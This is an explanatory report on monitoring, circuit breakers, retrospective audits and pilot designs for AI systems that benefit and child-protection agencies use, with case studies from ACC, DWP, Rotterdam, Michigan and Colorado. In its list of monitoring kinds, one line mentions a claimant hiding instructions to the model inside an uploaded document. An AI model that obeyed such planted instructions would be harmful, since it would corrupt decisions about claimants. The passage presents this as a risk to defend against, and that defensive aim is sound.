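# Testing monitoring and circuit breakers in live administrative AI systems

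## Administrative AI systems and the mechanisms that watch and stop them

An administrative AI system makes, recommends or prepares a public body's decisions about people, or tells people what the rules are. Benefits departments, accident insurers and child-protection services use these systems, mostly because caseloads are large and staff are few. A system can work well at launch and go wrong later, when the mix of cases changes, a data feed breaks or a supplier updates the underlying model.

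A monitor is any continuing measurement that can show a live system has gone wrong. When a measurement crosses a limit that the agency set in advance, the monitor raises an alarm. A circuit breaker responds to an alarm, or to an order from someone in charge, by limiting or halting the system and moving its work to a fallback, the process that handles cases in the meantime. The fallback is often staff working without the tool. Monitoring continues for as long as the service runs, unlike a retrospective audit, which examines past decisions, or a prospective pilot, which covers a limited number of new cases.

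One of the better-documented systems belongs to New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC), the state insurer that pays weekly compensation to injured people who cannot work. Its tool, HICO ("Highly Influenceable Claims Outcomes"), picks out weekly compensation claims for staff to review. According to internal documents reported in *ACC's 'fully operational' AI tool is finding claimants* (Bradley, 2026), the aim is to find claims "that can be suspended quickly by the clinical advisors". ACC began a trial in October 2025 and rolled the tool out in June 2026. By late November it had flagged 2,117 claims (2,177 by another count in the same article).

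Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model that helps choose which claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, staff should review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). A month earlier, the department stated in a written answer that it does not use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). The two statements are compatible because a review checks whether a claim is correct, and a claim can be incorrect without fraud.

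Other systems only give information. America.gov, a US government chatbot that opened in September 2026, uses more than 29,000 official sources to answer questions about benefits and eligibility, but cannot yet file an application, according to The News International's *US launches America.gov, an AI chatbot for navigating federal services* (2026). The British government's app has a similar tool, GOV.UK Chat, which Government Digital Service's *Download the GOV.UK app* (2025) still labels "experimental". Some systems make the decision themselves. New Zealand officials called letting AI make certain benefit decisions a "no-brainer", according to Otago Daily Times' *Using AI for benefit decisions a 'no-brainer'* (2026).

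### Why these errors differ from a firm's

A benefits agency lacks the clearest sign a firm has of a faulty system, which is customers leaving. Shoppers whom a retailer treats badly can go elsewhere, and the retailer notices the lost sales, but benefit claimants have only one agency to deal with. When someone wrongly loses a benefit, the unpaid money appears as a saving in the agency's accounts.

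The decision also has legal force, so it stands until the agency or a tribunal changes it. The person it harms has to seek that change, often after payments have stopped, and may not know that software played a part in the decision.

A software fault also recurs in every case that meets the same conditions, whereas a clerk who misreads a rule affects only the cases that clerk handles. Michigan's system for detecting unemployment-benefit fraud, MiDAS, falsely accused about 40,000 people in its first two years, according to Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*. A later state review of 22,000 fraud determinations found no fraud in 93 percent of them, or roughly 20,500. An error rate that high is easy to detect, since anyone who rechecked 20 of those determinations at random could have expected to find 18 or 19 wrong.

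### The path of a case

A claim passes through five stages: input data, model output, staff decision, notice and appeal. Suppose a man with a sprained back has drawn weekly compensation from ACC for three months. His file holds the input data, which are medical notes, correspondence with his doctors, scans, and transcripts of "recovery check-in" conversations with his case manager. HICO runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5, a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce text). During the trial, the model output for each claim was a label of "suspend", "client on track" or "cannot assess".

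A "suspend" label led to an "Auto Alert" task, which a case manager had to treat as high priority and review within 72 hours. If the case manager took it further, a clinical adviser assessed the claim. Staff could decide on no action, more rehabilitation or financial support, or suspension. If they chose suspension, the claimant received a letter giving notice and could then ask for a review of the decision, the first step in an appeal.

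ACC says that HICO only points staff to cases, and that any recommendation to suspend comes from a case manager. How far that protects claimants depends on how independently staff judge the cases. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy watchdog for the EU's own institutions, warned of automation bias, in which people accept a suggestion because a machine produced it. The EDPS advises treating a system as if it were deciding alone when staff rely heavily on its recommendations.

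The ACC trial shows how hard it is to tell from outside whether an alert influences the advisers who review a claim. Guidance had staff ask the adviser a leading question, "why you think incapacity is not related to the covered injury", although the pre-written question to the adviser was more neutral. Bradley reported that advisers recommended suspension in about 15 percent of claims that staff reviewed manually and in 23.5 percent when HICO was used. The tool may be better than staff at finding people who no longer qualify, or advisers may recommend suspension more readily when a claim comes with an alert. Both explanations fit the percentages, and only a fresh decision by someone who has not seen the alert could distinguish them.

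A monitor can sit at any of the five stages, and a circuit breaker can cut at most of them.

| Stage | What a monitor can measure | Where a circuit breaker can cut |
|---|---|---|
| Input data | Missing fields, broken feeds, a caseload unlike the test cases | Keep the affected claims out of the system and send them to staff |
| Model output | Share of claims flagged, by week and by group of claimants | Stop new flags, for every claim or for one type |
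| Staff decision | How often staff overrule the output; how often experts reach a different decision | Hide the output, so that staff decide unaided |
| Notice | Number and type of adverse letters | Hold the letters and keep paying |
| Appeal | Share of decisions that reviewers overturn | Too late to prevent the decision; the agency can pause its effects and reopen similar cases |

Early measurements are available quickly but reveal little about whether decisions are right. The share of claims flagged is known the same day, and it would have exposed the first version of HICO, which marked roughly 80 percent of claims for possible suspension. Human checks found the false positives, and ACC changed the selection criteria and the prompts, the model's written instructions. The third version, which ACC kept, flagged about half. But a system can flag a normal share of claims and still flag the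 wrong people. Appeals are better evidence of whether decisions were right, but they come months later and cover only the people who appeal.

*ACC defends AI assessment tool amid surge in claim suspensions* (Walton, 2026) reports that ACC sent 26,305 suspension letters in 2024, 54,139 in 2025 and 68,147 in the first ten months of 2026. The yearly count had doubled before the June 2026 rollout, and 2,117 flags are far too few to explain the rise. Michael Frampton, a deputy chief executive of ACC, pointed to a change in practice, saying that ACC now sends the same letter when a medical certificate runs out and it has made a final payment.

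The EDPS also recommends a smaller cut-off inside the system that stops individual claims. If income records conflict with a claimant's declared income, for example, the system should alert a member of staff and hand the claim over. This handles unusual cases, but not ordinary ones that the system gets wrong without flagging any uncertainty. For those, the agency needs a circuit breaker that stops the whole stream of claims.

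### Errors, alarms and delay

For a system that looks for claims to stop, a "positive" is a flag. A true positive is a flag on a claim that no longer meets the rules, and a false positive is a flag on a claim that does. A true negative is a sound claim that the system passes over, and a false negative is an unsound one that it misses. (Where a system looks for claims to approve, a positive may mean approval, so it pays to check which way round an agency uses the words.)

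Officials do not always publish figures for both false positives, which burden claimants, and false negatives, which cost the government money. Michigan's MiCARA, a tool that checks food-aid cases before approval, made 17,500 reviews within three months and identified $150,000 in potential payment errors, but the state has not disclosed how often it flags a case wrongly, Blake reported. ACC has disclosed a little more about HICO. Half of the claims it flagged led to no change, as Walton reported, and Frampton could not say how the other half divided among increases, modifications and suspensions. Because HICO is meant to find claims to suspend, a flag that leads to an increase is also a false positive, even though the claimant benefits. At least half the flags were therefore false positives, if staff decided correctly. Nobody can work out the number of false negatives from these figures,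 because they cover only flagged claims.

Staff can still catch a false positive. The serious harm comes with a wrongful adverse decision, which is a decision against a person that a correct application of the rules would not have made. Headline error rates can leave out these wrongful decisions. In SNAP, the US food-aid programme, the main payment error rate covers overpayments and underpayments, while wrongful denials go into a separate measure, as one finance expert pointed out to Blake. Under a new federal law, most states with a payment error rate of 6 percent or more will eventually have to pay part of the benefits themselves. That gives them a stronger reason to lower the main rate than to look for eligible people they turned away.

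A monitor can give an alarm when the system is working properly (a false alarm), miss a fault altogether, or detect it late. Detection delay is the time from the start of a fault to the alarm. A tighter limit shortens this delay but produces more false alarms, each of which may halt a working system and leave people waiting for money.

### Six kinds of monitoring

In March 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a survey of the field under the number AI 800-4. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, drew on three workshops in 2025 and on 87 papers. They sorted monitoring into six kinds, all of which have a use in a benefits agency:

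- **Functionality monitoring** measures whether the system still works as intended, for instance whether its recommendations follow the benefit rules.
- **Operational monitoring** covers the infrastructure: outages, slow responses, lost files.
- **Human factors monitoring** concerns how people and the system interact, including how clear and how good its output is. The rate at which caseworkers overrule it belongs here.
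- **Security monitoring** looks for openings to attack and misuse, such as a claimant hiding instructions to the model in an uploaded document.
- **Compliance monitoring** checks the system against laws, regulations and standards. Does every refusal give the reasons that the law requires?
- **Large-scale impacts monitoring** follows wide downstream effects, which for a benefits agency might mean debt or eviction among people it refused.

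Wrongful adverse decisions fall mainly under functionality monitoring. Human factors monitoring is nearly as important, because a caseworker who signs whatever the system recommends adds no protection.

The overall finding was that best practices, validated methods and even a common vocabulary are still "nascent". Some of the gaps affect things a circuit breaker needs. The correct answers for checking a live system often come late, cost a lot or never arrive. Workshop participants wanted thresholds that would trigger corrective action, and one found it unclear what the plan was after a monitor detected an anomaly. US federal agencies already have continuous-monitoring requirements despite these gaps.

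Rao and colleagues report what practitioners and researchers say they lack, but they tested no methods. Their literature search stopped in June 2025, and they were thinking more about generative AI (systems that produce text or images) than about the scoring models that many agencies use. They also pass on a suggestion that usable methods may already exist in research that never mentions AI. That seems likely, because factories and hospitals have tracked error rates for decades.

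### An imagined benefits agency

An imagined agency decides 10,000 claims a week. An AI system recommends an outcome for each claim, and a member of staff makes the decision. In normal operation, 4 in 100 decisions wrongly go against the claimant, so 400 people a week lose money they should have had. The agency's own records don't distinguish them from people it refused correctly.

To estimate the rate, the agency keeps a reference sample. Each week, expert staff decide 200 randomly chosen claims afresh, without seeing the system's output, so automation bias cannot affect them. In a normal week they should find about 8 wrongful adverse decisions, each representing 50 in the full caseload. The count varies by chance, so 5 one week and 11 the next would be unremarkable.

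Suppose that an update to the model doubles the rate to 8 in 100. The agency then makes 800 wrongful adverse decisions a week, 400 more than usual, and the expected count in the sample rises from 8 to 16. If detection takes three weeks, the fault produces 1,200 extra wrongful adverse decisions before anyone gets an alarm; if it takes one week, the fault produces 400. But the first week's sample may contain 12. A count of 12 occurs in about 5 weeks out of 100 when the system is sound and in 6 or 7 out of 100 after the doubling, so on its own it gives almost no indication of whether the rate has changed.

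## Auditing past decisions

A single week's sample is weak evidence, but after a year the imagined agency has 520,000 decisions that a retrospective audit can examine. The agency's own analysts, a national audit office, a regulator or a team of journalists can each do such an audit, though with very different amounts of access.

### The steps of an audit

The auditor starts by writing down a question that the records could answer, before opening the data, so that nobody can later pick whichever comparison looks best. For example, the auditor could ask what share of the claims the agency refused in 2025 met the rules, and whether that share was higher for claimants over 55, rather than the vaguer question of whether the system is fair.

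The auditor next needs each case record as it stood on the day of the decision, and the version of the model that ran at the time. A file that staff have since updated no longer contains what the system received. The auditor runs the old inputs through that version of the model and compares the results with the scores on file. If they differ, a field, a setting or the version is wrong. Once they match, the auditor can also try invented cases, such as the same claimant with one answer changed, to see how much that answer affects the score.

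Establishing the correct outcomes is usually the hardest step. Ideally, experts re-decide a random set of old cases under the same conditions as the weekly reference sample, without seeing the first decision. They also need to know whether to judge a decision on what the agency knew then or on everything that has come to light since, because the choice affects the result. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) describes a recheck of fraud findings from the state's MiDAS system. In one batch, 15 percent of the reversals came after staff reached the claimant and learned something new, and another 7.5 percent rested on information that had arrived after the original decision. An auditor who asked only whether staff had read the file correctly might not count those as errors.

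The auditor then calculates error rates for each group of claimants. There are several such rates, and they can conflict. For example, a tool's flags can be equally accurate for two groups even though it flags sound claims from one group at twice the rate of the other.

Last, the auditor states how uncertain the results are. Suppose experts re-decide 1,000 of the imagined agency's old cases and find 40 wrongful adverse decisions. The true rate probably lies between 3 and 5 percent (a 95 percent confidence interval, from a method that captures the true rate 19 times in 20). If 100 of those cases and 4 of the errors come from one group, its interval runs from about 1 to 10 percent, which is too wide to tell whether the group fares better or worse than the rest. To compare small groups, the auditor therefore has to draw extra files from them.

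| Step | Access needed | Who can grant it |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the question | The rules in force and a description of the system | The agency, often through published documents |
| Obtain records and model | Case-level inputs, scores and decisions; the model file | The agency and any supplier; failing them, an information regulator or a court |
| Rebuild scores | Code, settings and a secure computer to run them on | The agency's technical staff or the supplier |
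| Establish correct outcomes | Full case files and trained decision-makers | The agency, within data-protection law |
| Compare groups | Age, sex, ethnicity and similar data | The agency, if claimants supplied the data |
| Report uncertainty | Numbers of cases, how staff selected them, and permission to publish | The agency |

An agency that bought its system may have no model to give an auditor. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 39 fact sheets that vendors had completed for US local governments and found that the answers often lacked the detail on design and evaluation that agencies need. Some vendors treated the sheets as marketing. The paper also cites earlier research on records requests to 42 US agencies, which found that the agencies consistently lacked basic information about their own systems, such as the training data. An agency has the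 most leverage before it signs, so the contract is the place to secure audit access.

To audit past decisions, outsiders depend on freedom-of-information law, parliamentary questions and litigation. *The Inscrutable Code?* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards, 2025) argues that the British Parliament and courts are poorly equipped to scrutinise automated decisions. It proposes making algorithmic audits part of the duty of candour, which requires a public body to give the court the relevant facts when someone challenges its decision by judicial review.

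### Why recorded outcomes mislead

An agency learns whether a claim was sound only if someone chooses to check it. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, where a "label" is a known outcome. Suppose half of the imagined agency's 10,000 claims come from West district and half from East, and staff have always checked more of the claims from West.

| | East | West |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 5,000 | 5,000 |
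| Claims that break the rules (unknown to the agency) | 500 (10%) | 500 (10%) |
| Claims that staff investigated | 250 | 1,000 |
| Breaches on record | 25 | 100 |
| Breaches on record, as a share of all claims | 0.5% | 2% |

The districts are identical, yet the records make West look four times as risky. A model trained on these records, with unchecked claims counted as sound, would send even more West claims to investigators, who would then record more breaches there. An auditor testing the model against the same records would conclude that it worked.

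Counting only the investigated claims removes the bias in this example, because staff found breaches in 10 percent of them in both districts. This works because the investigated claims here are typical of their district, but real investigators usually choose claims that look suspicious. Bias can also affect the recorded outcomes. If investigators decided doubtful West cases against the claimant, and so recorded 50 sound claims as breaches, West's rate would be 150 in 1,000, or 15 percent. Collecting more records of the same kind would not correct this error.

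Random investigation is the best remedy. If staff check 200 randomly chosen claims in each district, they should find about 20 breaches in each, a rate of 10 percent with a confidence interval of roughly 6 to 15 percent. The drawback is that some people face an investigation although nobody suspects them of anything. Investigators should not know why they received a case, or their expectations will bias the new outcomes too.

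If the agency cannot investigate claims at random, an auditor can calculate bounds on the breach rate. The lower bound treats every unchecked claim as sound, and the upper bound treats every unchecked claim as a breach. East's range is 25 to 4,775 breaches in 5,000 claims, or 0.5 to 95.5 percent, and West's is 2 to 82 percent. These ranges are nearly useless by themselves, but a modest assumption narrows them. If staff picked the more suspicious claims to check, the breach rate among unchecked claims should be no higher than among checked ones, which was 10 percent in both districts. This narrows the ranges to 0.5 to 10 percent for East and 2 to 10 percent for West, and the auditor can say that the records give no good reason to think West is worse.

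The third remedy, re-deciding old files, is good at catching misapplied rules. It is much worse at catching errors that depend on facts missing from the file, such as undeclared income, and files that nobody investigated tend to contain little information.

### Rotterdam's welfare model

Rotterdam used a machine-learning model, which it had built with the consulting firm Accenture, to decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. Between 2017 and 2021, the model ranked every recipient by a risk score between 0 and 1, and officials investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked people in an average year.

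According to Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023), the investigative newsroom spent two years on the project and filed more than 100 information requests in a dozen countries. Of the dozens of cities it contacted, only Rotterdam agreed to share its code. The city also handed over its list of input variables, performance evaluations and data scientists' handbook, and it released the model file when it faced possible court action.

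With the file, Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED could calculate scores themselves and see how each of the 315 inputs affected the result. The inputs included age, gender, language skills, neighbourhood and the length of a person's last romantic relationship. Some were caseworkers' impressions, such as how well someone could persuade others. A comment about low self-esteem could count as grounds for suspicion. Staff bias could therefore enter the scores through the inputs as well as through past outcomes.

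Lighthouse Reports concluded that the model discriminated by ethnicity, age, gender and parenthood, and experts who examined it judged it little better than random selection. The reporters had the model itself, so the evidence is strong on how it produced its scores, but weaker on how many people the city investigated without cause. An auditor needs reliable outcome data to determine how often the model was wrong about a group, because a higher average score for that group is not enough to show this.

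### Universal Credit advances

In Britain, new Universal Credit claimants can ask for an advance, a repayable sum to live on until their first payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to estimate the probability that each request is fraudulent. High-risk requests go to an employee, who approves or refuses them. DWP had the outcomes as well as the model's scores.

Public Law Project complained in *DWP's annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered* that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) had mentioned a fairness analysis in an annual report without publishing the findings. The charity later used freedom-of-information law to obtain an 11-page analysis from February 2024. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported that it showed statistically significant disparities by age, disability,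 marital status and nationality. The Stack reported that MPs had also asked for the results, "in confidence if necessary", and that a senior official promised them that analysts who did not run the system would oversee future analyses.

A full assessment, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), followed in July 2025. It covered all the requests that the model scored between April 2024 and March 2025, keeping one at random for anyone who had made several. For each group, it calculated two ratios against a comparison group, one for how likely the model was to refer a request and one for how likely a referral was to end in refusal.

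| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral ends in refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | Reported none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The figure of 49.24 for people aged 66 and over is the least reliable, because they made up only 0.1 percent of the data. The 55–65 row is more worrying, because the model referred these claimants nearly three times as often as those aged 35 to 44, and staff refused a smaller share of the referrals. DWP acknowledged that for some age groups the model "is not working as effectively as we would expect" and promised to retrain it, but still judged that there were "minimal concerns" of discrimination.

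The nationality row still shows a disparity, though it looks milder because staff refused referred requests from both groups at about the same rate. If the model refers one group's requests 2.27 times as often with equal accuracy, those requests are also about 2.27 times as likely to be referred and then approved. The department delayed these people without finding a reason to refuse them, although the delay was short, with a median of one day.

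All of this depends on counting a referral as correct whenever staff refused the advance. Nobody re-decided the cases independently, so a mistaken refusal counts as a success for the model. The model was also trained on outcomes of this kind, described as "historic Advances outcome data" in DWP's later transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*. Staff do not see the risk score or know that the model sent them the case, which should limit automation bias.

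DWP also partly addresses selective labels by sending staff a random sample of low-risk requests. It combines these "in equal proportions" with a random sample of high-risk ones, and reports that the model is 2.9 times as effective at finding fraud as this mixed sample. If "equal proportions" means half and half, the ratio could not exceed 2, because the mixed sample's refusal rate would be half that of the high-risk group even if staff refused no low-risk requests. If it means that DWP drew the same fraction of each group, the sample mirrors the whole caseload and 2.9 is possible. The second reading seems more likely, but DWP published the ratio without the refusal rates that would confirm it.

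The gaps in the group data are harder to fix. DWP analyses a protected characteristic (a trait covered by equality law, such as race or sex) only if at least 70 percent of claimants have supplied it. Among the high-risk referrals, only age met that threshold. Trendall (2026) reported in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* that Amnesty International told MPs the department may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination".

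In 2026, Sir Peter Schofield, the department's top civil servant, told MPs that over three years staff had refused about 7,000 requests that the model had marked as high-risk, which saved less than £5 million, according to Trendall. That is about 2,300 refusals a year, in a service that paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25. The department puts total losses from fraud and error on advances at between £0 and £60 million for that year, compared with £20–85 million in 2021–22. It has no formal programme of random enquiries to measure them more precisely, according to a summary of Schofield's letter by Beyond the Vote (2026). The ranges for the two years overlap, so they do not by themselves show that losses fell.

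Access still depends on who is asking. The transparency record omits 17 fields on the ground that fraudsters could use them. In October 2026 an MP asked for referral and outcome rates by protected characteristic, and the answer on UK Parliament's website contained none. The Public Accounts Committee, Parliament's spending watchdog, has obtained more information by letter. *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), dated 10 July and published on 3 September, is about an assessment of the model's effectiveness.

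DWP gave even more access to the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which oversees EU citizens' rights in Britain, showing it classified data, including on a site visit. IMA (2026) reported that the authority was satisfied that nationality "is not a risk factor in the model". That assurance concerns the model's inputs, but other inputs can differ between UK and non-UK nationals, and the ratio of 2.27 shows that referrals differed, whatever the cause.

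### Michigan's fraud findings

The often-quoted 93 percent error rate for MiDAS comes from state data that Congressman Sander Levin released in December 2016. Bridge Michigan reported that the agency had reviewed 22,427 of 53,633 computer-made findings and confirmed 1,462. The rate is correct for the reviewed findings, but these were fewer than half of the total. Headlines such as the one on Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) applied the rate to all the findings.

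In August 2017, the state finished re-examining 62,784 fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015 that nobody had appealed, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| How the agency made the finding | Cases | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
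| All | 62,784 | about 70% |

The better figures are therefore 85 percent for computer-only findings and 70 percent for all reviewed findings. If the first 22,427 cases were all computer-only, the agency reversed only about 74 percent of the remaining computer-only cases, so the early batch was unusually bad. The error rate was about half as high when investigators were involved. They may have prevented errors, or the cases the computer sent them may have been stronger from the start, and the review cannot show which.

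Reversals also need careful interpretation. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency explained that in most of them, the person had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. The accusation and penalty were wrong, although the overpayment was often real. Some reversals reflected missing evidence. In the batch of staff-assisted cases that the state described in May 2017, 72 percent of reversals involved wages that the agency had averaged over a whole quarter. Averaging made someone who earned all their wages in January, lost their job in February and claimed benefits in March appear to have worked while claiming. After the US Department of Labor disallowed the practice, reviewers reversed these findings unless an employer supplied weekly figures, and employers often did not.

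The state's auditor general found that fraud findings survived only 8 percent of appeals. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) turned this into a second figure, a 92 percent error rate for the whole system, but people who appeal are more likely than others to have a good case. Judges also sided with the agency in only 21 percent of appeals that did not involve fraud, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016).

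Even the lowest of these rates is dreadful, and an auditor could have found part of the cause without statistics. The software treated a claimant's failure to return a questionnaire as fraud, according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a summary of a federal appeals ruling. Anyone who read the program's rules could have asked whether the claimant had received the questionnaire.

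### What the record can and cannot settle

Rare harms are easier to find in a large set of past decisions. Suppose a fault in the imagined agency's system affects one claim in 5,000, perhaps because it mishandles a particular kind of pension. That is 2 claims a week, or about 104 a year, enough for an auditor searching a year of records to see the pattern. A trial on 2,000 new claims would have a two-in-three chance of including no such case.

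Auditing past decisions also exposes nobody to new risk, and it can lead to redress. Michigan, for example, began refunding $20.8 million after its review. Outsiders can do the audit if they get the material, which matters when an agency has reasons to avoid examining its own decisions.

However, audit results come late. Michigan stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases alone in August 2015 and took two more years to finish the count. An audit also covers only one version of a model and one period's claimants. Once DWP retrains its model, the ratios for 2024–25 no longer describe the system in use.

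The biggest gap in an audit of past decisions is how staff would respond to the tool. An agency considering a new tool can run last year's claims through it and count the flags. It cannot learn from those files whether caseworkers would follow the flags, dispute them, or give less attention to claims the tool did not flag, because the staff who made those decisions had no such tool. Even a long record of staff working with a tool applies only to the way they used it then. DWP's refusals came from employees who did not know that a model had picked the case. If the department showed them the risk score, they might well refuse more of the same requests.

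## Running a pilot in a live service

An agency can learn how caseworkers will respond to a new tool only by trying it on new cases, and the people in those cases may lose money if the tool works badly. A careful agency therefore starts with pilot designs in which the tool affects nobody, and lets it affect people only to answer questions it cannot answer with those designs.

| Design | What it shows | What it risks | When to choose it |
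|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample before any pilot | How common breaches are, and which cases the tool and the staff would each have picked | Checks on people nobody suspects | Past outcomes cover only the cases that staff chose |
| Shadow run | Whether the system copes with live data, and how often it disagrees with staff | Very little, if the output stays hidden | Before first use and after each major update |
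| Live use on a slice of cases | What staff do with the output, and what goes wrong in practice | Wrongful adverse decisions in the slice | Practical problems are the main worry |
| Staggered roll-out | The tool's effect on whole offices | Every office has the tool by the end | The tool changes how a whole office works |
| Randomised trial | The tool's effect on decisions and on people | Months of exposure for part of the caseload | Nobody knows whether the tool helps or harms |

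### Before the tool affects anyone

Many public bodies go straight from work on historical data to a pilot. A European Commission study found that projects often reached adoption before anyone noticed biased recommendations, legal obstacles or resistance from staff. In *Random Sample as a Pre-pilot Evaluation of Benefits and Risks* (2024), Vethman, Schaaphok and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, propose an extra step before the pilot to find such problems earlier. Their example is a welfare office with a model that ranks recipients for fraud inspections.

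The office picks 100 recipients at random, without using the model, and inspects them in the usual way. Afterwards, other inspectors name the ones they would have chosen, and the model scores the same 100 people. The office knows the outcome of every inspection, so it can count how many breaches each method would have found or missed, and how many honest people each would have selected for inspection. The exercise also tests the inspectors' judgment, which agencies tend to take for granted when they decide whether to adopt a tool.

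The number of inspections a pilot needs depends on what it is meant to measure. Vethman and colleagues calculate that if about 10 percent of recipients break the rules, roughly 50 random inspections will estimate that rate to within 8 percentage points. But 50 inspections will find only about 5 breaches, too few to judge a model by. Even 100 inspections would find only about 10, and if the model had flagged 7 of those, the share of all breaches it catches could be anywhere from 35 to 93 percent. With 1,000 inspections and 70 out of 100 breaches flagged, the range narrows to between 60 and 79 percent. A sample of 100 is therefore enough to identify a very poor model, but not to distinguish a good one from a mediocre one.

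The TNO proposal assumes that a random inspection does less harm than one that follows a hunch or an opaque score. That seems right for fairness between groups, but the person inspected may still feel accused. Inspectors may also take less care over a case if they know it was chosen at random, which is another reason not to tell them.

A shadow run tests the system on new claims as they arrive, without showing its output to the staff who decide them. It can reveal incomplete data feeds, scores that arrive too late to be useful, or a caseload that no longer resembles the training data. It also allows a comparison with staff that requires few expert decisions. Suppose the imagined agency runs its system in shadow for four weeks, and the system and the staff disagree on 3,000 of 40,000 claims. Experts need to re-decide only disagreements, because when the system and the staff give the same answer,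 both are right or both are wrong. The experts re-decide 300 randomly chosen disagreements without knowing who gave which answer, and agree with the staff in 180 and the system in 120. This is a 20-percentage-point advantage for the staff on the 7.5 percent of claims where the two disagree, so the system deciding alone would make about 1.5 more errors per 100 claims than the staff, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.7 to 2.3.

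A shadow run hides the system's recommendations from staff, so it cannot show whether staff would reject the bad ones or accept them without scrutiny in live use. The run is safe only while the output stays hidden. If a list of flagged claimants reaches an investigator, the agency has begun live use without any of the safeguards.

### Live use in part of the service

The simplest live pilot gives the tool to one office or uses it for one type of claim. Staff see the output and claimants feel the effects, so problems come up that nobody could have found in a file, such as a screen that caseworkers misread or a letter that omits the reason for a refusal. A small pilot can be enough to end a project. Amsterdam, for instance, dropped a model for checking welfare applications after trying it live.

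Piloting the tool in one slice of the service is much less useful for measuring the tool's effect, because there may be no fair comparison. Agencies like to start with the office that is most eager to take part. If wrongful adverse decisions become less frequent there, the cause may be the office's staff rather than the tool.

A staggered roll-out deals with this by choosing at random when each office starts using the tool. If the imagined agency has 20 offices, for example, five could start each month. Analysts compare the offices that have the tool with those still waiting in the same month, so that a rule change or a seasonal rush affects both groups equally. This method suits a tool that changes the routine of a whole office, where switching it on for one claim and off for the next would be impractical.

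By the fourth month of the roll-out, every office has the tool and none is left for comparison. If appeals take six months, the agency won't learn of a problem from them until the roll-out has finished. It needs to leave enough time between steps to observe the slowest outcome it cares about, or choose an outcome it can measure sooner, such as the results of having experts re-decide cases.

### Two randomised trials in child protection

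A randomised trial assigns cases at random to be handled with or without the tool, so the two groups differ only by chance and by the tool. Two of the most informative trials in public administration come from American child protection, where staff have minutes to decide which reported families to investigate.

*Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) describes a pilot in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. Each weekday morning, teams of about five social workers discussed new child welfare reports and chose about 30 percent of the families to visit. For a random half of households, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 for each child. The score estimates the chance that the authorities will place the child in foster care within two years, from less than half a percent at a score of 1 to 48 percent at a score of 20. It is based mainly on the family's past contact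 with the service and excludes the new allegation, which the team had just heard read aloud. Workers did not have to look at the score, but they recorded it in at least 73 percent of the discussions where it was available.

The trial covered 4,681 children. Grimon and Mills measured what happened to them using statewide hospital records. This was a good choice because the agency whose judgment is in question decides on investigations and removals, but it doesn't decide whether a child has a broken arm. They combined six kinds of hospital visit that research links to maltreatment into one index of harm.

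| Outcome | Change with the tool | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Harm index | 0.05 standard deviations lower | 0.046 |
| Injury admissions | 21 percent fewer | 0.068 |
| Admissions related to substance exposure | 44 percent fewer | 0.063 |
| High-priority admissions | 13 percent fewer | 0.112 |
| Visits with a maltreatment diagnosis | 16 percent fewer | 0.585 |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the tool made no difference. People are likely to quote the 21 percent figure for injuries, but it is fairly uncertain. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 43 percent to a rise of about 2 percent, so an agency should not base its plans on the exact figure.

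The harm index is only just statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold, so it matters whether the researchers chose their measures before seeing the results. According to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of economics experiments, they set out their hospital measures in detail in September 2022. The trial had ended by then, but the hospital records had not yet arrived. However, they did not specify the combined index in advance. Other ways of building it gave similar results, the weakest with a p-value of 0.10.

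The most useful finding for other agencies is that the tool seems to have helped teams choose better within every level of risk, visiting more of the children who later came to harm and fewer of those who did not. The total number of investigations did not change, and teams did not investigate high-scoring children more often. Discussion notes suggest that the score saved workers from searching through family history and left them more time for the new allegation. Nobody could have predicted these effects from the model's accuracy on old cases.

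The results on race are encouraging but based on small samples. Without the tool, Black children with below-median scores were 60 percentage points more likely to face an investigation than other low-scoring children, and with it the rates were similar. Only 170 children in the trial were Black, and some of the groups in that comparison had barely more than 20 members. The tool also appeared to narrow gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant result for these gaps taken together because a statistical command mishandled the comparison. The corrected estimates are still large, but their margins of error include zero.

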